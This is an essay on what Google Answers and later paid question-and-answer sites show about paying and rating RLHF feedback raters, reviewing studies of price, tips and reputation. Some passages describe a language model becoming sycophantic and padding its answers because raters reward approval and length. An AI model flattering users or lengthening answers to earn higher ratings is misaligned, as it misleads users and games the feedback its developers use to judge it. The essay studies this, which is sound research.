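# What paid question-and-answer markets show about paying and rating human feedback raters

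## Buying answers and buying judgements

Paid question-and-answer markets are websites where people offer strangers money to answer their questions. The best-known example is Google Answers, which ran from April 2002 to the end of 2006. Economists and information scientists studied it because the site left a public record of the questions, the prices offered, the answers, the customers' ratings and any extra payments. They could use that record, along with questions they posted and paid for themselves, to work out how money and reputation affected the answers.

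Companies that build AI language models now pay people, called feedback raters, to judge which of a model's answers is better, and they train the model on those judgements. Buying judgements poses much the same problems as buying answers. The buyer cannot easily tell good work from bad by looking at it, and what earns the seller a reward may differ from what the buyer wanted.

### How Google Answers worked

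Askers on the site posted questions and offered money for answers. Google selected the people who answered and called them "Researchers". According to *Knowledge Market Design* (Chen, Ho and Kim, 2008), Google vouched for their skill at searching the web but did not claim that they knew the subject. In *Information for Sale*, West (2002), a freelance librarian, describes becoming a Researcher by sending a letter about her background, answering some sample questions (one asked for the films in which Elvis plays a character who dies) and signing a contract.

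A sale began when the asker wrote a question and set a posted price, the payment offered before any answer existed. The price could be from $2 to $200, though West remembered an earlier range of $4 to $50. The asker also paid a $0.50 listing fee, which Google kept whether or not anyone answered. An answerer who wanted the job then locked the question, which stopped anyone else from answering it for four hours, or eight if the price was $100 or more. In the summer of 2002 the lock had lasted one hour, then two, and West describes answerers racing to lock questions before they knew whether they could answer them.

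If the lock ran out, the question went back to the pool. After a month without an answer it expired, and the asker lost fifty cents. Any registered user could also post a comment for free, and sometimes a comment answered the question well enough that no paid answer was needed.

When an answer arrived, the answerer received 75% of the posted price and Google took 25%. On a $20 question, the asker paid $20.50 in all, the answerer earned $15 and Google earned $5.50. The asker could add a tip after receiving the answer, and Google took no share of it. Tipping was introduced six months after the launch, according to *Social Preferences?* (Regner, 2009).

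An unhappy asker could request clarification and, if that failed, have the question posted again or apply for a refund. At launch these steps had a fixed order, and Internet News' *Google Selling Answers* described the refund as the remedy for a second vague answer. Accounts differ on who made the final decision. Edelman (2004), in *Earnings and Ratings at Google Answers*, writes that Google's staff decided whether an answer was unacceptably poor under the site's rules. To West, who answered questions on the site, the asker seemed to have the final say. In the first months Google paid the answerer even when the asker got a refund. Later it did not, which West thought discouraged people from trying hard or tricky questions. Refunds were rare. Regner counted 182 among 57,833 answers, or about 0.3% (the paper prints 0.03%, which doesn't match its own counts).

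Finally, the asker could rate their satisfaction with the answer from one to five stars. The site displayed each answerer's average rating, which served as a public reputation score, along with the number of questions they had answered, the number of refunds, and all their past answers with ratings. A low rating did not reduce the fee for that answer, but Google could dismiss an answerer who received too many low ratings.

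### The size of the market, and its free rival

Rafaeli, Raban and Ravid made the standard early count, which Chen and colleagues report. It covers the 29 months from June 2002 to October 2004.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions posted | 77,675 | |
| Questions with an official answer | 37,971 | 49% of questions |
| Questions with comments only | 21,828 | 28% of questions |
| Answers that the asker rated | 23,869 | 63% of answers |
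| Answers that the asker tipped | 7,504 | 20% of answers |

The average question was priced at $19.37, though a few expensive questions pulled that average up. Edelman, using data to November 2003, found that more than 78% of questions were priced at $20 or less, with clusters at round figures such as $50 and $100. Half of the answered questions were answered within three hours.

*How social motivation enhances economic activity and incentives in the Google Answers* (Rafaeli, Raban and Ravid, 2007) puts the workforce at about 500. Regner found 571 answerers over the whole life of the site, serving 31,120 askers, most of whom asked only one question. The busiest answerer wrote 3,591 answers. Nearly everyone else earned little. Edelman found one person who had earned about $17,000 from more than 900 answers, while West made $176 in four to six weeks.

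Sources disagree about the total number of questions. Chen and colleagues and Edelman both give 53,087, the number the archive listed after the site closed. Regner's program requested every question number from 1 to 787,274 and found 146,656 questions. Regner's figure is the better guide to how much business the site did, and it suggests that the share of questions answered fell. That share was 39% over the site's whole life, against 49% in the 29 months above. If the two counts are comparable, fewer than 30% of the questions outside those 29 months, most of them from the last two years, received answers.

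By then askers had a free alternative in Yahoo! Answers, where any registered user could reply to any question and answerers earned points and levels instead of money. The asker picked a "best answer" from the replies. *Knowledge Sharing and Yahoo Answers* (Adamic, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) reports 8.45 million answers to 1.18 million questions in one month, from 433,402 answerers and 495,414 askers. Google Answers never had nearly that much activity in a month. *Google Runs Out Of Answers* (Gupta, 2006) puts Yahoo's audience at 14.4 million people in the month before Google closed its site.

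Harper, Raban, Rafaeli and Konstan, however, posted questions to several sites in a controlled study, *Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites* (2008), and found that Google Answers typically gave better answers than the free sites. Because the study compared whole sites, it doesn't show how much of this advantage came from paying for answers. Google Answers' selected workforce, star ratings and refunds may also have contributed. Researchers who varied the price within Google Answers disagreed about whether paying more produced better answers.

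### How human judgements train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer when nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, then follow three steps.

1. People compare answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, a feedback rater reads both, and the rater marks the better one. The result is a preference comparison: a prompt, two answers and a record of which one won.
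2. A second model learns from the comparisons. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and produces a number. Training adjusts it until the answer that raters preferred tends to get the higher number in each pair. A bigger gap between two scores stands for a higher probability that a person would choose the higher-scoring answer (the Bradley–Terry formula does the conversion).
3. Developers train the original model to score well. It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note one restraint: a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started.

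In the third step, the reward model rates answers in the raters' place, so nobody has to read them. If the model has learned errors from the raters' judgements, those errors also affect its ratings of answers the raters never saw.

RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, but developers now use other training methods as well. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as one part of "post-training", the set of methods that turn a raw language model into a useful product. Where a computer can check the result, as it can with much of mathematics and programming, developers increasingly reward the model for being right and need no rater's opinion. Some methods also skip the reward model and train directly on raters' comparisons of responses. Human preferences remain important for style and other qualities that are hard to measure, but these have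 no answer key, so a developer has little to check the raters against.

### Principal, agent and hidden effort

In this kind of purchase, economists call the person who pays for the job the principal and the person who does it the agent. Hidden effort is work whose amount or care the principal cannot observe, and therefore cannot pay for directly.

The difficulty follows from the agent's side of the bargain, which *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) writes as a subtraction:

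*U = G(w) − E(θ)*

Here *G(w)* is what the payment is worth to the agent, θ is the quality of the work, and *E(θ)* is the burden on the agent of working at that quality. If the payment doesn't depend on θ and care takes effort, an agent who considers only this sum does best by taking less care. The principal can tie the payment to some sign of quality, but that sign may be unreliable. The terms must also leave the agent better off than turning down the work.

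Edelman points out that on Google Answers, neither the asker nor Google could see how much time an answerer spent. They saw only the finished text, but the asker could at least read it and follow its links. A preference comparison gives the buyer far less to inspect, because the rater only marks one of two answers.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater as someone who, on each task, either judges attentively or flips a coin. Suppose 70% of people would prefer answer A to answer B. An attentive rater then has a 70% chance of choosing A, and a coin-flipper has a 50% chance. A single vote for B is very weak evidence that a rater was flipping a coin, since three in ten attentive raters would also choose B. To tell the two kinds of rater apart, the company needs a long run of judgements and something to compare them with.

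### Two comparisons

There are two ways to map the old market onto the training of models, and they give the feedback rater opposite roles.

| | Google Answers | The rater as answerer | The model as answerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Answerer | Feedback rater | Language model |
| Product | An answer | A judgement of two answers | An answer |
| Who assesses it | Asker | The company that buys it | Raters or users |
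| What the supplier gains | Posted price, tip, stars | Wages, perhaps a bonus | A higher score in training |

If the rater corresponds to the answerer, the company is the principal and the rater is the agent. The rater sells a judgement whose quality the company cannot easily see. Companies deciding how to pay raters can draw on evidence about whether a higher price bought more effort or better answers, and on evidence about tips and public reputation.

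When the model is the answerer, its customers are the raters and the users who press a thumbs-up button under an answer. Training moves the model towards answers they approve of, which are not always right. One customer offered West $4 for the exact source of a quotation commonly attributed to a certain author. After a long search, West reported that nobody could verify the attribution. The customer replied that "attributed" meant the author had said it, and gave the answer one star. This is a single anecdote and gives only West's side, but a confident invention might well have earned a higher rating. The corresponding fault in a language model is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the model should correct or disagree with them.

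Careless rating and an honest preference for flattery call for different remedies. A company can try to pay for more careful rating, but better pay won't change the rating from someone who reads both answers closely and honestly prefers the flattering one.

Neither comparison is exact. An asker on Google Answers bought an answer, such as the date of a patent or the name of a nightclub, in order to use it, and so had a fair chance of finding out if it was wrong. A feedback rater makes many small judgements for a company that is not the user of the answers. The company combines the rater's judgements with other people's and trains a model on them all, so the finished model's performance is, as Liu and colleagues put it, an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy" sign of any one rater's effort. There is often no correct judgement to find, because two attentive people can reasonably prefer different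 answers. Answerers also chose their questions and built up a public record under a fixed name, whereas raters, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe them, work inside managed production systems, often as crowdworkers or contractors. A finding about the effect of paying $30 for one question on an open market may therefore not apply to feedback raters.

The model also fits the answerer's role badly because it earns no money, gives up no free time, and cannot leave a badly priced question for somebody else, as the answerers did with most of the questions on the site. The *E(θ)* in the formula therefore has no obvious counterpart, and results about how to get more effort from people have little bearing on models. The evidence on what customers reward when they rate an answer does carry over. A user who rates the reply to their own question is quite close to an asker. A paid rater is further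 off, because they read a reply to somebody else's prompt and have no use for it.

The pressure to please is also stronger in training than on the site. An answerer collected the posted price even if the asker left no star rating, and 37% of the answers in Rafaeli, Raban and Ravid's count had none. West could decide that placating an angry customer was not worth $4. But in the third step of RLHF, the reward is just the predicted approval minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

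## Price, effort and answer quality

Google told its customers that a higher price would buy more of a Researcher's time. Its pricing guide, which Chen and colleagues reprint, suggested $10 to $15 for half an hour's work, at least $50 for a complex question in several parts and $200 for four hours or more. The model of hidden effort gives little reason to expect a higher price to buy more work, because a higher fixed price encourages a Researcher to take the job but adds little incentive to do it better.

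Chen, Ho and Kim thought that a higher price might still increase effort through reciprocity, the tendency to repay generosity. An answerer who is offered $30 for a question that looks worth $20 may work harder because it seems fair. The researchers tested this in a 2005 field experiment, buying answers on the live site from people who didn't know they were in a study.

### One hundred library questions

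The experimenters needed questions on which extra work could improve the answer. They took them from the Internet Public Library, a free reference service founded at the University of Michigan in 1995, whose volunteers recorded how long each answer took. They chose open-ended questions that had taken a volunteer about an hour. Research assistants then tried to answer the questions themselves, and the team dropped any question that an assistant could answer within ten minutes or could not answer within thirty.

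The remaining 100 questions were ordinary ones that people might ask at a library desk. They included whether chicken soup helps a cold, what goes into an oil well after it runs dry, and whether a cat that gnaws a metal lamp might have pica. Chen and colleagues estimated that answering a question about women's rights in Afghanistan could take from 20 minutes to five hours.

The researchers posted the questions between July and December 2005, usually four a day, one under each of four payment schemes. Each question had a new user name so that answerers could not recognise a customer who had tipped generously before. In the two tip schemes, an assistant added a line to the question promising, for example, an extra $10 once an answer arrived, or $10 "if your answer is good".

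| Scheme | What the answerer received | Answers analysed, from 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $15.00 | 17 |
| $30 | $22.50 | 23 |
| $20 plus a promised $10 tip | $25.00 | 18 |
| $20 plus a $10 tip for a good answer | $25.00 with the tip | 17 |

In total, 76 of the 100 questions received answers, four of them only after a second posting. The team discarded one answer that only pointed to other users' comments, which left 75.

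The team posted each question under only one scheme, so comparing $20 with $30 also means comparing different questions. In the 2008 draft, the team explains how it spread the questions over time but doesn't mention assigning them to schemes at random. *Price-based online knowledge markets*, a project summary from the US graduate research training programme IGERT, calls the experiment "randomized". But with about 20 answers per scheme, even random assignment could easily have given one scheme more of the hard questions.

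Chen and colleagues measured answer quality by the median of the overall scores, from one to five, given by eight trained judges who saw neither the price nor the answerer's name. The site kept no record of working time, so the team used the number of words in an answer to measure effort. They based this choice on 14 cases in which an assistant asked the answerer, as soon as the answer appeared, how long it had taken. The reported times had a correlation of 0.635 with word count.

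That is weak evidence. A correlation of 0.635 means that differences in reported time account for about 40% of the differences in length, and with only 14 cases the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.87. The sellers also had some reason to round up their times, because they were reporting them to a customer who had just received their work.

To check its results over a wider range of prices than $20 and $30, the team also drew 125 answered questions at random from the 10,317 it had downloaded from the site's public archive. The trained judges scored these answers in the same way. Most of the paper's statistical strength comes from these archived answers, for which ordinary askers had chosen the price.

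### What price did to length and quality

Chen and colleagues estimated how answer length and quality varied with price, tip, the answerer's reputation score and the number of questions the answerer had handled. They did this separately for the 75 experimental answers, the 125 archived answers and all 200 together. The table gives the main coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how far an estimate might be off by chance, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is usually treated as indistinguishable from zero.

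| | 75 experimental answers | 125 archived answers | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra words per dollar of price | 7.5 (23.0) | 13.1 (2.5) | 12.6 (2.1) |
| Extra words per dollar of tip | 16.9 (21.2) | 25.5 (19.4) | 27.1 (13.8) |
| Extra words per star of reputation | 1,369 (434) | 1,073 (614) | 1,144 (414) |
| Quality per dollar of price | −0.035 (0.035) | −0.000 (0.002) | −0.001 (0.002) |
| Quality per dollar of tip | −0.009 (0.032) | 0.001 (0.016) | 0.005 (0.013) |
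| Quality per star of reputation | 1.358 (0.670) | 0.742 (0.501) | 0.996 (0.396) |

The quality figures come from an ordered probit, a model for scores in ordered categories. It assumes that the judges' five-point scores reflect a continuous quality scale, on which one unit is one standard deviation of the variation the model leaves unexplained. A coefficient of 1 is therefore a large effect, but it does not mean one extra point out of five.

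The paper's best-known finding is that higher prices brought longer answers but not better ones. Across all 200 answers, each extra dollar was associated with about 12.6 more words, a result very unlikely to be due to chance.

Nearly all of the evidence linking price to answer length comes from the archive. Among the 75 experimental answers, each extra dollar was associated with an estimated 7.5 more words, with a standard error of 23. Within two standard errors of that estimate, raising the price from $20 to $30 might have shortened a typical answer by almost 400 words or lengthened it by more than 500. The experiment was too small, and its two prices too close together, to show whether price affected length.

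The archive gives a much more precise estimate because its prices ran up to $200. But the askers chose those prices, and Google told them in its guide to offer more for harder questions. In its examples, Google priced a question about Ted Williams's batting average at $2 to $5 and one about how infants bond with their families at $100. The second needs a longer answer regardless of how hard the answerer works. The trained judges had scored every question for difficulty, so Chen and colleagues could have controlled for it, but the regressions in the draft do not include those scores.

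None of the three price coefficients for quality differs reliably from zero. In the experiment, the effect of going from $20 to $30 could have been anywhere from lowering quality by about one unit to raising it by about a third of a unit, so a large improvement looks unlikely but a modest one remains possible. The archive's estimate is very close to zero, with a narrow margin of error. It has the same weakness as the estimate for length, though the bias probably runs the other way. If askers paid more for hard questions, and hard questions tend to get worse answers, this could cancel out a real benefit from paying more.

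In the experiment, paying $30 instead of $20 produced no detectable change in the length or quality of answers. The usually quoted claim that higher pay produces longer answers depends on archived questions, whose prices were not assigned by an experimenter.

These figures come from the November 2008 draft. Chen and colleagues kept both main findings in the abstract of the article published in 2010, but changed the lesson they drew. In the draft's abstract they stressed the importance of reputation systems, and in the published one they added "the limitation of monetary incentives". The experimental answers don't support a conclusion that strong, because they provide little evidence about prices below $20 or above $30.

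### Promised tips

Promising a tip had no significant effect on the length or quality of answers in the experiment. Trained judges' scores also did not differ significantly between answers given under a firm promise and those given when the tip depended on a good answer (p = 0.633). Chen and colleagues had expected the firm promise to produce better answers because it showed trust.

In practice the two schemes paid almost the same. The assistants were to add the conditional tip if they thought an answer deserved at least four stars, and they paid it 17 times, which matches the 17 answers analysed. The draft gives an answerer's expected earnings as $21.80 under this scheme and $25 under the firm promise, but the $21.80 averages the 17 tips over all 25 questions, including those that no one answered. Calculated per answered question, as for the other three schemes, earnings under the conditional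 scheme were also about $25.

Answerers could not know in advance that the assistants would be so easily satisfied. They also had little reason to trust either promise, because it came from a user name with no history and Chen and colleagues knew of no earlier asker who had promised a tip in advance. The number of answers is consistent with such distrust. The tip schemes would have paid an answerer $2.50 more than the $30 scheme, but they drew 18 and 17 answers, about as many as the plain $20 scheme, while the $30 scheme drew 23.

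Chen and colleagues instead conjecture that answerers took the promise as a sign that the asker was nice and did not count it as part of the pay. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from the possibility that answerers did not believe the promise, because every promise came from a stranger.

The pooled estimate is 27 more words per dollar of tip, which is close to statistically significant. It should not count as evidence that tips lengthen answers, because askers in the archive chose the tip after reading the answer. If they tipped more for long answers, the estimate could be the same even if no answerer wrote more in hope of a tip.

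### Reputation

Answerers with higher reputation scores wrote longer answers, and the trained judges rated their answers higher. This is the clearest result among the 75 experimental answers, where both coefficients are statistically significant at the conventional level. Both fall just short of significance among the archived answers alone.

The coefficients are per star, but hardly any answerers differed by a whole star. The average satisfaction rating on the site was 4.63 out of five, so most answerers' ratings must have been close together near the top of the scale. A tenth of a star is a more realistic difference, and in the experiment it was associated with about 137 more words and 0.14 more units of quality.

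Chen and colleagues see this as an argument for reputation systems. They argue that a good score helped answerers in two ways. Askers sometimes requested an answerer by name, and other answerers seemed always to respect these requests. An asker who was unsure about an answer might also give a well-regarded answerer the benefit of the doubt. Answerers would therefore work hard to protect their scores.

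But the experimenters did not assign reputations as they did prices; they took whichever answerer locked the question. A skilled searcher gets good ratings but would write good answers even if the site showed no stars. Someone who usually writes long answers may get good ratings because of their length, since Edelman found that askers rated longer answers higher. Answerers with high scores may also have been better at picking questions that suited them.

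If a score only identifies people who were already good, a buyer gains by choosing high scorers but can't conclude that scoring makes people try harder. A company that ranks its feedback raters can use the ranking to decide whom to keep whether or not scoring motivates them, but it has reason to expect that telling raters their scores would improve their work only if scoring does motivate them.

More experienced answerers wrote slightly shorter answers, about 17 words shorter for every hundred earlier answers in the pooled data, but the quality was no different.

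### Writing longer to show effort

If higher prices did bring longer answers but not better ones, one possible explanation, suggested by Chen and colleagues, is that answerers wanted to look as if they had earned the money. In their account, an asker judges whether a fee was fair by the effort behind the answer as well as by its quality. An answerer who doesn't know how to make a $50 answer better than a $20 one can still make it longer, and both sides take length as a sign of effort.

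Google's pricing guide would have encouraged this by telling askers that their price would affect the length and detail of the answer. Someone who paid $50 and got two paragraphs had reason to feel cheated, even if the answer was right. Edelman's finding that longer answers earned higher ratings also fits, because it means padding would have worked.

Still, this is a conjecture about motives, because Chen and colleagues did not ask answerers why they wrote as much as they did. Expensive questions in the archive may have needed longer answers. In the experiment, the team picked questions that an assistant could answer within half an hour, so answerers who made an honest effort for a second hour may only have found more sources for a point already settled. The asker would see the same long answer whether the answerer was trying to help or trying to look hardworking.

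A feedback rater who only marks the better of two answers cannot show effort by writing more. But a language model can lengthen its answers as easily as any Researcher could, and training will push it to do so if raters mistake length for thoroughness.

### Evidence that paying more did work

Harper and colleagues compared Google Answers with free sites and found that paying more led to better answers. They used 126 questions, according to the University of Minnesota's press release, *Study finds you get what you pay for* (2008). The questions asked for facts, opinions and advice, such as which actress spoke the first female line in a talking film and how best to barbecue spare ribs. A panel of evaluators judged the answers.

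The best answers came from Google Answers when the researchers paid $10 or more. Those answers were long and detailed, with many links to sources. At $3, Google Answers did no better than Yahoo! Answers, which did better than reference librarians and an "ask-an-expert" site. The researchers attributed Yahoo's results to the number of people who contributed to each answer.

Gary Hsieh also found, in a controlled trial of a paid question-and-answer service, that payment raised the average quality of answers. Hsieh, Kraut and Hudson mention that result in *Why Pay?* (2010), a later study whose own results were closer to Chen's.

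This later study used data from Mahalo Answers, a site that opened in December 2008. Askers could post a question for free or offer a reward of a dollar or more. Anyone could answer, and several people could answer the same question. The asker then chose a best answer, and its author got the reward. The average reward was under $3.

Hsieh and colleagues drew 800 questions at random, half of them with a reward from the asker. For each question, they paid about nine workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to read it without its answers and rate how difficult, urgent and sincere it seemed and whether it asked for facts, advice or opinions. With these ratings, the researchers could control for difficulty when comparing rewards, which the regressions on the Google Answers archive had not done.

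Paid questions got 4.2 answers on average and free ones got 2.2, but the comparison is unfair because the site displayed paid questions at the top of its home page. Hsieh and colleagues therefore compared paid questions with each other in three price bands ($1, $2 to $3, and $4 to $100).

Higher-priced questions got longer answers. The coefficients were 0.22 for the middle price band and 0.25 for the top one, which the paper describes as answers 22% to 25% longer "on the logged length". Because the researchers used base-10 logarithms, these coefficients correspond to answers about 66% and 78% longer than those to $1 questions. The difference between the middle and top bands was not significant, so most of the increase came between $1 and the middle band.

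Questions offering $4 or more also received 1.25 times as many answers as $1 questions, and 1.33 times as many answers from "star" answerers, whose average rating was above the site's median. Rewards of $2 or $3 made no difference to either count.

To measure quality, Hsieh and colleagues checked whether the asker had given the best answer at least three stars out of five, which the site defined as "good". Higher rewards raised the estimated probability of a good rating by 8 to 13 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that money failed to help, because the margins of error include both a slight loss and a large gain. The researchers also doubted the measure because many answers had no rating, some askers may have rated kindly to stay on good terms with answerers, and paying may have made askers either stricter or more inclined to believe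 they had got their money's worth.

On Mahalo, where askers set the price, difficulty was the only characteristic scored by raters that predicted how much a paying asker offered. Difficult questions were less likely to end in a well-rated answer. If askers on Google Answers behaved similarly, the flat relation between price and quality in its archive could hide a real benefit from paying more, and the relation between price and answer length could partly reflect harder questions. Mahalo was a cheaper and more sociable site, so the comparison is only suggestive.

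### Why the experiments disagreed

Chen and colleagues thought their result might differ from Harper's because of the judges. Their judges had trained as librarians, while Harper's were undergraduates studying English. Chen and colleagues argued that people without a librarian's training tend to score long answers higher, so Harper's panel may have rewarded effort rather than quality. If higher prices produce longer answers, such a panel would find that higher prices produce better answers.

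There is some support for the premise. Edelman's finding about star ratings is consistent with it, and Chen and colleagues cite work by Adamic and colleagues on Yahoo! Answers, where length alone predicted which reply the asker would pick as best about 62% of the time. But those are askers' choices, and a panel of evaluators may not choose as askers do. The panels are also less different than they seem, since seven of the sixteen trained judges had taken English degrees before library studies. Having both kinds of judge score the same answers would test the idea directly, but without that comparison it remains a reasonable guess.

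Chen and colleagues also pointed out that Harper's panel scored the official answer and any free comments together, whereas the trained judges saw only the official answer. They argued that a proper estimate of price's effect should leave out the comments, because only the Researcher was paid.

That is sound advice about measurement, but it explains the conflict only if expensive questions drew more or better comments. If cheap and expensive questions had attracted equally good comments, including them would have made the two packages more alike, and Harper's panel should have found a smaller effect of price than the trained judges did, not a larger one. Perhaps expensive questions did draw more or better comments, since Google had said that it would recruit Researchers from among the commenters, and a $50 question may have been a good place to get noticed.

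Hsieh and colleagues favoured a version of this explanation. They pointed out that the studies in which payment helped had scored all the responses to a question, while the one in which it didn't had scored only the official answer. On Mahalo, larger rewards left the best answer about as good but attracted more answers from people with strong records, so an asker who read them all might well have been better off. This explanation fits a site where several people compete for one reward, but it applies less easily to Google Answers, where the lock allowed only one Researcher to answer the question.

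The two teams also compared different prices, which neither explanation takes into account. Harper's team found a difference in answer quality between $3 and $10 or more, while Chen's team looked for one between $20 and $30. Both could be right if quality improves with price until the fee covers a proper search, then levels off. Google's guide described $2 to $5 as the price of a single link or fact and $10 as enough for half an hour's work, which was about as long as Chen's questions needed. An experiment that starts at $20 would miss any improvement below that. The archived answers do include low prices and show no rise in quality as the price goes up, but askers set those prices themselves and were probably offering $3 for easy questions.

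The best-supported explanation separates the effect of price on whether a question gets answered from its effect on the quality of the answer. *Re-examining price as a predictor of answer quality* (Jeon, Kim and Chen, 2010) reanalyzed the data from both experiments and found that a higher price made an answer more likely but, among answered questions, had no significant effect on quality.

The simple model of hidden effort predicts this pattern, which also shows how two teams could get different results from similar behaviour. Chen's team analysed 17 answers from the $20 scheme and 23 from the $30 scheme. Suppose every answer deserved four out of five. A researcher who compares only the answers finds no difference between the schemes. A researcher who scores each unanswered question as zero gets an average of 2.7 for the $20 questions and 3.7 for the $30 ones, although the answers are no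 better. Harper's panel judged comments along with answers, so a milder form of this effect could have occurred whenever a low-priced question attracted only comments.

The evidence that price attracts answers is mixed. The gap between 17 and 23 answers would occur by chance roughly 7% of the time if price made no difference. In the archive that Chen and colleagues downloaded, 38% of questions priced at $5 or less had an answer, compared with 36% of those between $10 and $25 and 39% of those between $25 and $100. The share rose only for questions above $100, to 46%. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Yang, Adamic and Ackerman of Taskcn, a Chinese site where people competed for a posted prize, which found that larger prizes drew more views but no more entries. Difficulty probably partly explains the flat shares in the archive, since a hard question at $50 may be no more tempting than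 an easy one at $5. Jeon and colleagues had the advantage of using prices that experimenters had set.

Comparing only answered questions can mislead if price affects which questions get answered. At $20, answerers could skip the difficult questions and take the ones they expected to answer well. If $30 persuaded someone to attempt the difficult ones too, those answers would lower the $30 average. Paying more could then have improved the answer to any given question while the two averages stayed level.

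## Tips, reputation and sellers who set their own price

Promising a tip made no detectable difference in Chen, Ho and Kim's experiment. But ordinary askers on Google Answers often tipped without promising to, and answerers may have worked a little harder for people who had tipped before. Regner studied these tips across the site's whole archive.

Because a tip is paid after the answer is written, it can raise effort only if the answerer expects it while working and thinks it depends on how good the answer is.

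### How a voluntary payment can raise effort

Regner treats each sale as a game with three moves. The asker sets a price, the answerer decides how hard to work, and the asker reads the answer and decides whether to tip. If askers care only about money, nobody tips, because they already have the answer. Answerers foresee this and do just enough to collect the price. Both sides can lose as a result, since both might have preferred a careful answer for an extra $10.

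Some askers, however, like to repay kindness even at a cost. Regner's model gives them an extra source of satisfaction. In simplified notation, the asker's total is

*U = m + ρ × k × b*

Here *m* is the asker's material gain, *k* is how kind the asker is to the answerer, *b* is how kind the asker believes the answerer has been, and ρ is how much the asker cares about repaying kindness. Regner measures kindness from the midpoint between the best and worst outcomes one person could have given the other, so an outcome above the midpoint is kind and one below it is unkind.

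Suppose, for example, that the price is $20 and the only possible tip is $10. A careful answer is worth $50 to the asker and a hasty one $24. An asker who tips only for careful work ends up $20 ahead after a careful answer and $4 ahead after a hasty one. The midpoint is $12, so *b* is +8 for careful work and −8 for hasty work. Likewise, *k* is +5 with a tip and −5 without. After a careful answer, tipping costs $10 but raises the last term from −40ρ to +40ρ, so the asker tips if ρ is above 1/8. After a hasty answer, tipping costs $10 and also lowers the last term, so the asker doesn't tip.

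The answerer has to guess what kind of asker posted the question. If being careful takes $4 worth of extra effort, it pays only when the chance of a $10 tip is above 40%.

A visible record of past tips gives selfish askers a reason to tip too, if they have more questions to ask. Answerers who see that an asker has tipped before will expect another tip, so a tip now can buy careful answers later. A selfish asker has no reason to tip for the last answer. The strategy also depends on some askers tipping out of real reciprocity, because otherwise answerers would have no reason to expect past tippers to tip again.

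Regner's setting resembles laboratory experiments by Fehr, Gächter and Kirchsteiger, in which participants acting as firms could pay to reward or punish participants acting as workers after the work was done. Many did so although it only cost them money, and the workers tried harder than they did when firms had no such option. In an earlier paper on the same site, *Why Voluntary Contributions?* (2005), Regner concluded that deliberately leaving part of the payment out of the contract can keep effort high.

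### Who tipped

Google introduced tipping in October 2002. Askers tipped only six of the next 1,000 answers, but in November they tipped almost 19%. Over the rest of the site's life they tipped 12,109 of 51,445 answers, or about 24%, and the median tip was $5.

People who asked only one question tipped 15% of the time. A tip could not help them get later answers, so Regner treats this as the minimum share of askers who tip out of reciprocity. The rate was 23% among people who asked two questions and 35% among those who asked ten or more. Regner attributes the 20-percentage-point difference between one-time askers and those who asked ten or more to strategy.

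Satisfied customers coming back could produce the same pattern. Subtracting the one-time askers from Regner's figures for all first answers shows that about a quarter of the people who later returned had tipped for their first answer. They may have tipped to build a record because they already planned to return, or they may have returned because they were pleased with the answer. Regner checked whether one-time askers had received worse answers and found that theirs were just as long for the price as other people's first answers. That doesn't settle the matter, because a long answer can still disappoint.

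The site's closure helps test whether askers tipped strategically, to build a reputation. Google announced on 28 November 2006 that the site would soon stop taking questions, after which a record of tipping would be of no use to askers. Among answers that came within ten days of the question, Regner found that repeat askers still tipped 44% of the time, and 31% of the time when the question was their last. This is weak evidence against a large share of tipping being strategic, because there were only 26 final questions, of which eight received tips.

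Mapping Ignorance's *A field experiment on social preferences using Google Answers* summarises the version Regner published in 2014, which sorts the site's heaviest users into three types. About 38% always tipped good answers, 35% tipped them except after their last question, and 27% hardly tipped at all. If that sorting is right, strategy did affect tipping among these users.

### Did answerers work harder for people who tipped?

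Regner measured effort by dividing an answer's word count by the price of the question, on the assumption that askers paid more for harder questions. By this measure, askers were only slightly more likely to tip for more effort. One of Regner's regressions implies that doubling the words per dollar of an average answer raised the chance of a tip by about one percentage point. Answering a request for clarification was associated with an increase of more than six points. The size of the tip depended mainly on the price of the question.

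With an average tip of about $9, raising the chance of a tip by one percentage point is worth about nine cents. An answerer facing an unknown asker therefore had almost no financial reason to write more. Answerers had more reason to make an effort for an asker with a long record of tipping. Regner's main evidence that they responded to this is that the gap in effort between tipped and untipped answers grew with the asker's experience.

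| Which of the asker's answers | Number | Share tipped | Words per dollar, untipped | Words per dollar, tipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31,120 | 18% | 71.5 | 81.9 |
| Second to ninth | 14,256 | 28% | 68.6 | 87.3 |
| Tenth or later | 6,069 | 41% | 75.3 | 97.1 |

Askers had no tipping record when they posted their first question, so the gap of about ten words per dollar must come from askers tipping longer answers or from differences between their questions. The gap of about 22 words in the bottom row could reflect answerers favouring known tippers, although experienced askers may also have become choosier about what they tipped.

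A separate regression tests this more directly by relating effort to the share of earlier answers that the asker had tipped. This share made no positive difference until the asker had received a few answers. If Regner used natural logarithms, an asker who had always tipped could expect about 4.6 more words per dollar by the tenth answer than one who never had. On a $20 question, that is about 90 more words, compared with an average answer of 620 words.

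Even this modest effect might not reflect extra effort. Regner controlled for the question's subject but, apart from price, not for its difficulty, and regular tippers may have asked questions that needed longer answers. Among experienced askers, the tipped questions also had slightly lower prices ($19.04 on average, against $20.98), which raises words per dollar even if answers stay the same length.

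Regner also reports that effort, measured in words per dollar, rose from 56 to more than 73 once tipping became possible. The later figure is adjusted upward for the year. Without that adjustment, words per dollar fell to 52, because prices grew faster than answer length. The claim that tipping raised effort across the whole site therefore depends on the adjustment.

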